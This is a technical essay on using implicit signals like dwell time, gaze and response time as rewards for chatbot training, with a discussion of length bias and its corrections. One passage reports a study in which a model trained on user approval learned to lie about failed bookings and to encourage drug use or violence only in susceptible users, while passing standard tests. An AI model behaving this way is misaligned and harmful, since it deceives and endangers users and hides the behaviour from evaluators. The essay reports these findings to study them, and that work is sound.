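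Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released the update. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they have the same bias as the reward. A policy trained on dwell time would likewise look successful in a trial that measured dwell time. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, and the effect of the thumbs ratings alone is unknown because the update combined several changes.

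Signals of continued engagement are closer to dwell time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) uses a reward model to choose among a chatbot's possible responses. It reports longer conversations and an increase of over 30% in user retention, but neither result measures whether the conversations were better.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, measured both. Using 3.1 million messages from Meta's BlenderBot, they trained classifiers to predict how a user would respond. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate messages and sent the one with the highest score. The table shows the lead over the original chatbot in human comparisons (wins minus losses), and how often a language model judged the messages controversial or unfriendly:

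| What the classifier predicts | Lead over the original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply at all made the chatbot more provocative and no better. The percentages appear to be shares of 200 messages. If so, the rise in controversy is a little under two standard errors and the rise in unfriendliness only about one. Still, the choice of signal clearly mattered. A joyful reply is some evidence of what the user felt, but a user may reply to an insult as readily as to a good joke.

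Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, because the user couldn't see the error, and to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the policy learned to recognise them from their background details and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual. Mixing safety data into the training helped little. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

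Other language models played the users, and some were told to be gullible, so the study can't show how common gullible users are. It is relevant to dwell time because people differ in what keeps them reading. If alarming claims keep one reader on the page and long explanations keep another, a policy that can infer from the conversation which kind of reader it is talking to could learn to give each more of what holds their attention.

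### Mixing dwell time with stated preferences

Most of these cases also show problems with explicit feedback. Users gave the thumbs and hearts deliberately, and the WebGPT labels came from people paid to judge quality. A developer who rejects dwell time because it favours long answers will find the same bias in stated preferences.

Length may also be part of what people want, since a longer answer can contain more information. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, a simulated judge preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%.

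Even if the judge liked long answers, that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the length-trained policy did on WebGPT and RLCD, but those answers won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, respectively. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text. If so, a crude reward can still improve answers when another constraint keeps the text sensible.

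A weak signal may also be useful as a small part of the reward. Suppose stated preferences produce a reward of 1 × quality + 0.2 × log length, and the developer adds the dwell-time reward with a weight of w. For the 150-word and 400-word answers, the better one leads by

0.804 − 0.485w

It stays ahead until w exceeds 1.66. But every increase in w makes it easier for length to compensate for quality:

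| Weight on dwell time | How many times longer an answer must be to offset one point of quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 40 |
| 1 | 3.7 |

In exchange, the developer gets far more data. The reduction in noise could outweigh the added bias when ratings are very scarce, but when they are plentiful, adding dwell time this way mostly adds bias. Meta's results loosely follow this pattern. At a weight of 0.1, the chatbot received more hearts, became modestly less helpful and didn't visibly repeat its goodbyes, although it already said "bye" almost three times as often as before.

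Adding two rewards together is a crude way to combine them. Chang and colleagues instead used stated preferences to determine how much value to give a long look, and their language models' answers did not get longer. Han and colleagues propose optimising for hearts only among answers that already score high on helpfulness. They expect this to let the model say goodbye when the user is really leaving but stop it from doing so on every turn, though they leave testing this to future work.

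## Other uses of attention data, and tests that separate looking from liking

Rewarding a policy for holding people's attention is risky, but a developer can also use attention data to decide how much to trust people's stated choices. Gaze can show whether someone read both answers before choosing, and it gives some clues about how sure they were.

### What a person read before choosing

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people compared pairs of chatbot answers whose text stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it. The mouse record therefore shows roughly which words each person saw. People often stopped before the end, especially in the answer they rejected. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the rejected answer and 15.6 in the chosen one.

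Someone who never reached an answer's last paragraph can't have judged it. If the only serious error is there, their choice doesn't reflect it, but the reward model still trains on the whole text.

The simplest remedy is to drop comparisons that a person barely read. The mouse-tracking study dropped the 1.9% of trials in which people read less than a tenth of the words. Chang and colleagues set minimums for the share of characters a worker viewed and for the amount of gaze data inside the answer boxes. Of their 83 workers, 39 fell below one of these minimums. After checking the workers' written summaries as well, the researchers removed 24 workers and 9.4% of the tasks.

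A strict minimum on how much of each answer people must read can distort the results, because how much people read depends partly on what they prefer. Suppose 100 people compare a good answer with a bad one. Thirty give up on the bad answer after a few lines and choose the good one. The other 70 read both to the end, and 42 of them choose the good one. The good answer wins 72% of all the comparisons but only 60% of those in which people finished both answers, because the filter removed the clearest judgements. It is safer to check only that the person saw the opening of both answers.

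It is also unclear whether people who read more give better labels. In the mouse-tracking study, annotators who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. These percentages exclude words that a person uncovered for less than 160 milliseconds.

Another option is to train the reward model on only the part of each answer that the person reached. But people tend to stop sooner in answers they reject, so the model could learn to give low scores to text that breaks off early. That clue would be missing when the model later scored complete answers.

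### Response time as strength of preference

A stated choice shows which answer someone prefers, but not by how much. The time they take to choose may indicate the strength of the preference. In drift-diffusion models, people take longer to choose between options they value about equally, so a long response time suggests a weak preference. Response time can't show which option they prefer, because each comparison produces only one time.

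Suppose the running total of evidence starts at 0, and the person picks A if it reaches +1/2 and B if it reaches −1/2. The strength of the preference is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards A. The noise averages out to zero, so the average end point is this speed multiplied by the average time. Therefore

strength = mean end point / mean time

If people choose A 80% of the time, the mean end point is 0.8 × 1/2 − 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.3. If they take an average of 0.216 model time units to choose, the strength is 0.3/0.216 = 1.39.

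In this example, the choices alone would have given the same answer. With these barriers, the model's choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a reward difference of 1.39 also means that people choose A 80% of the time. Response time becomes more useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice:

| Strength of preference for A | Share who choose A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
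| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.216 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.121 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |

A developer would need hundreds of choices to tell a preference strength of 4 from a strength of 6, but the mean response time falls by almost a third between the two. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found this pattern in simulations, where response times improved the estimates when preferences were strong. When preferences were weak, response times added little but did not make the estimates worse.

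Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use the same ratio to help a reward model adapt to new people from a few of their choices, without retraining. They tested it on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, where each option gave them one of its two foods at random. The table shows how often a GPT-2 model predicted a choice correctly after seeing 16 examples:

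| | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| People similar to those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| New group of people | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Sun and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer model, which converts a summary of someone's choices into a reward by a fixed linear step, can't adapt to new people from choices alone. They call such adaptation fundamentally impossible, but their proof doesn't cover more flexible models. Choices do contain information about preference strength, as the 80% example shows, so a more flexible model might be able to recover it.

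The formula also holds only for averages, whereas many preference datasets have only one choice per pair. A single very fast choice would imply a very strong preference, even if it was an accidental click.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that is less sensitive to errors in the estimated times. Models trained with it learned image preferences more accurately than models trained on choices alone. However, the researchers simulated both the choices and the times with the kind of drift-diffusion model their method assumes.

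They also point out that response time includes the time people need to take in the options, which in language tasks may depend on the text. This is a serious problem for chatbot answers. At four words a second, the user with answers of 160 and 60 words needs 55 seconds just to read them, which is the entire logged time. Reading 5% more slowly would add almost three seconds, enough to hide a difference of a second or two in decision time.

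*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce such problems by comparing response times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices, and using only their order. With simulated times, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley-Terry training to match its performance. Response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' real choices between texts, even though the researchers also grouped comparisons by length.

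Agreement among the four annotators who rated each MultiPref pair was a better measure of preference strength than response time. Using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times may have failed because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair, which lengthened the recorded times.

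### Switching and confidence

Gaze may show uncertainty more directly. In their study of AI-generated images, Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate the choices that people had rated as high-confidence from those they had rated as medium or low:

| Information used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guessing "not high") | 55.0% | 0.50 |
| Response time | 58.1% | 0.66 |
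| All gaze measures | 62.4% | 0.67 |
| Number of switches between the images | 66.1% | 0.70 |

People switched more when they were unsure, and not just because they took longer. They also switched more often per second (0.38 times at low confidence and 0.31 at high). Switching was 8 percentage points more accurate than response time, but its AUC was only 0.04 higher, so it may be only slightly more informative.

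*Tracing How Annotators Think* provides some support from text. Annotators who disagreed with each other went back and forth between two answers more often.

Papadopoulos and colleagues propose giving confident choices more weight in training, dropping uncertain ones, or sending uncertain ones for a second review. A wrong weight does less damage than a wrong label, because it makes a choice count too much or too little but doesn't reverse it. However, the study did not test whether confident choices were better. Dropping uncertain choices would also remove many comparisons between answers of similar quality, which a reward model needs to rank good answers.

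### Six tests for a proposed reward

A developer who still wants to use gaze or dwell time as a reward can test for the main confounds. Each of these tests misses something:

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise placement and compare times by side | Position bias | Length and difficulty |
| Compare the reward with explicit judgements made later | Attention that people do not endorse, and difficulty that they dislike | Biases that the judgements share, such as a preference for length |
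| Lengthen or obscure an answer without improving it | Length and difficulty | Position, and looking that comes from making a choice |
| Drop gaze from the last second before the response | The late shift towards the chosen item | Earlier decisions, length and difficulty |
| Test on unseen users | Reliance on individual reading habits | Confounds that affect all readers alike |
| Retrain with shuffled gaze | Gains that come from the added model components | Any confound in the real gaze |

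To measure how strong the position bias is, the developer has to compare how long people look at the same answer on the left and on the right, because randomising placement doesn't show this by itself.

**Later judgements.** The developer should ask a random sample of users, since people who volunteer ratings may be unusual. Asking the next day separates the judgement from the looking that went into the original choice. With about 400 judgements, an agreement rate of 55% would be two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The developer should also run the test on a reward model trained on text alone, to see whether the attention data add anything. Repeating the comparison on pairs of equal length would help to expose a shared preference for length.

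**Edited answers.** An editor can write a padded version and a harder-to-read version of each answer, and judges can confirm that neither is better than the original. A reward model that scores text can score these versions without new readers, and it fails the test if it scores them above the original. The reward in the earlier dwell-time example would fail, because doubling an answer's length adds 0.55 to the reward, almost twice as much as one point of quality adds. A third version with an alarming but useless claim would test another way of holding attention.

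Dropping the last second of attention data before a choice may be enough for images but too little for text. In the mouse-tracking study, people went back to their chosen answer in 38.4% of cases, counting only visits of at least a second. A developer working with text should therefore try several cut-offs or drop the whole final visit. The test works only when people make an explicit choice.

**Unseen users.** To test a model on unseen users, all of a person's recordings must go into either the training set or the test set. Chang and colleagues appear to have divided their data by comparison, and 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks, so many workers probably appeared in both sets. This overlap may have had little effect, because adding an input that identified which of the five most active workers had made a choice did not improve the model. Holding out whole workers would settle the question.

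**Shuffled gaze.** Kaufmann and colleagues' results show why this control matters. When they ranked preference strength at random, their method still beat ordinary training of the same length on MultiPref's own test set, though not on RewardBench 2. Part of the benefit on MultiPref therefore came from the training method, not from information about preference strength.

Shuffling gaze data only among answers of about the same length is more informative. If the gain remains, the gaze data probably added little beyond length.

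### The cost of adjusting for length

If these tests reveal a length bias, subtracting the effect of length from the reward can reduce it, but can also remove reward that fuller answers deserve.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every doubling of length, whatever the content. Suppose also that in the training data, each doubling goes with a real improvement of 0.3 points. A developer who plots reward against length will find a slope of 0.8 per doubling. These are the results for a 100-word answer and a 200-word answer that adds a useful warning:

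| | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Uncorrected reward | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Reward after subtracting 0.8 per doubling | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward after subtracting 0.5 per doubling | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The full correction makes the warning useless. We can't tell from the logged data that 0.5 is the right amount to subtract, but we can tell from the padded answers, because padding changes length but not quality. Correcting dwell time for the time people normally need to read an answer carries the same risk.

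Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured what a length penalty does to a policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an ordinary reward model, with and without a penalty for each token:

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |

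The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model became less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty did not change TriviaQA accuracy or confidence, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can push the policy towards another. For example, a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. The experiment used only one policy model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ for other models.

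They also tested an existing length correction on five reward models. Across answers to all the questions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of these the link with length was stronger than before. This bias within questions matters because a policy learns from differences between answers to the same question.

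Other recent results are mixed. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.369 to 0.441 in one case and did not change it significantly in three others. Developers had already trained these reward models to avoid length bias, so there may have been little left to correct.

The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had more success. It left a correlation of 0.468, the lowest of those compared, and policies trained with it kept their performance on reasoning and knowledge tests. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect the real value of fuller answers.

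*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, which tries to separate quality from length by splitting the reward into a part for each and discarding the length part before training the policy. *CoLD* (2025) describes a method that keeps both parts and combines them differently for each query. This makes more sense when the right length varies. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol needs one number, but someone who asks how to distil it safely also needs the warnings.
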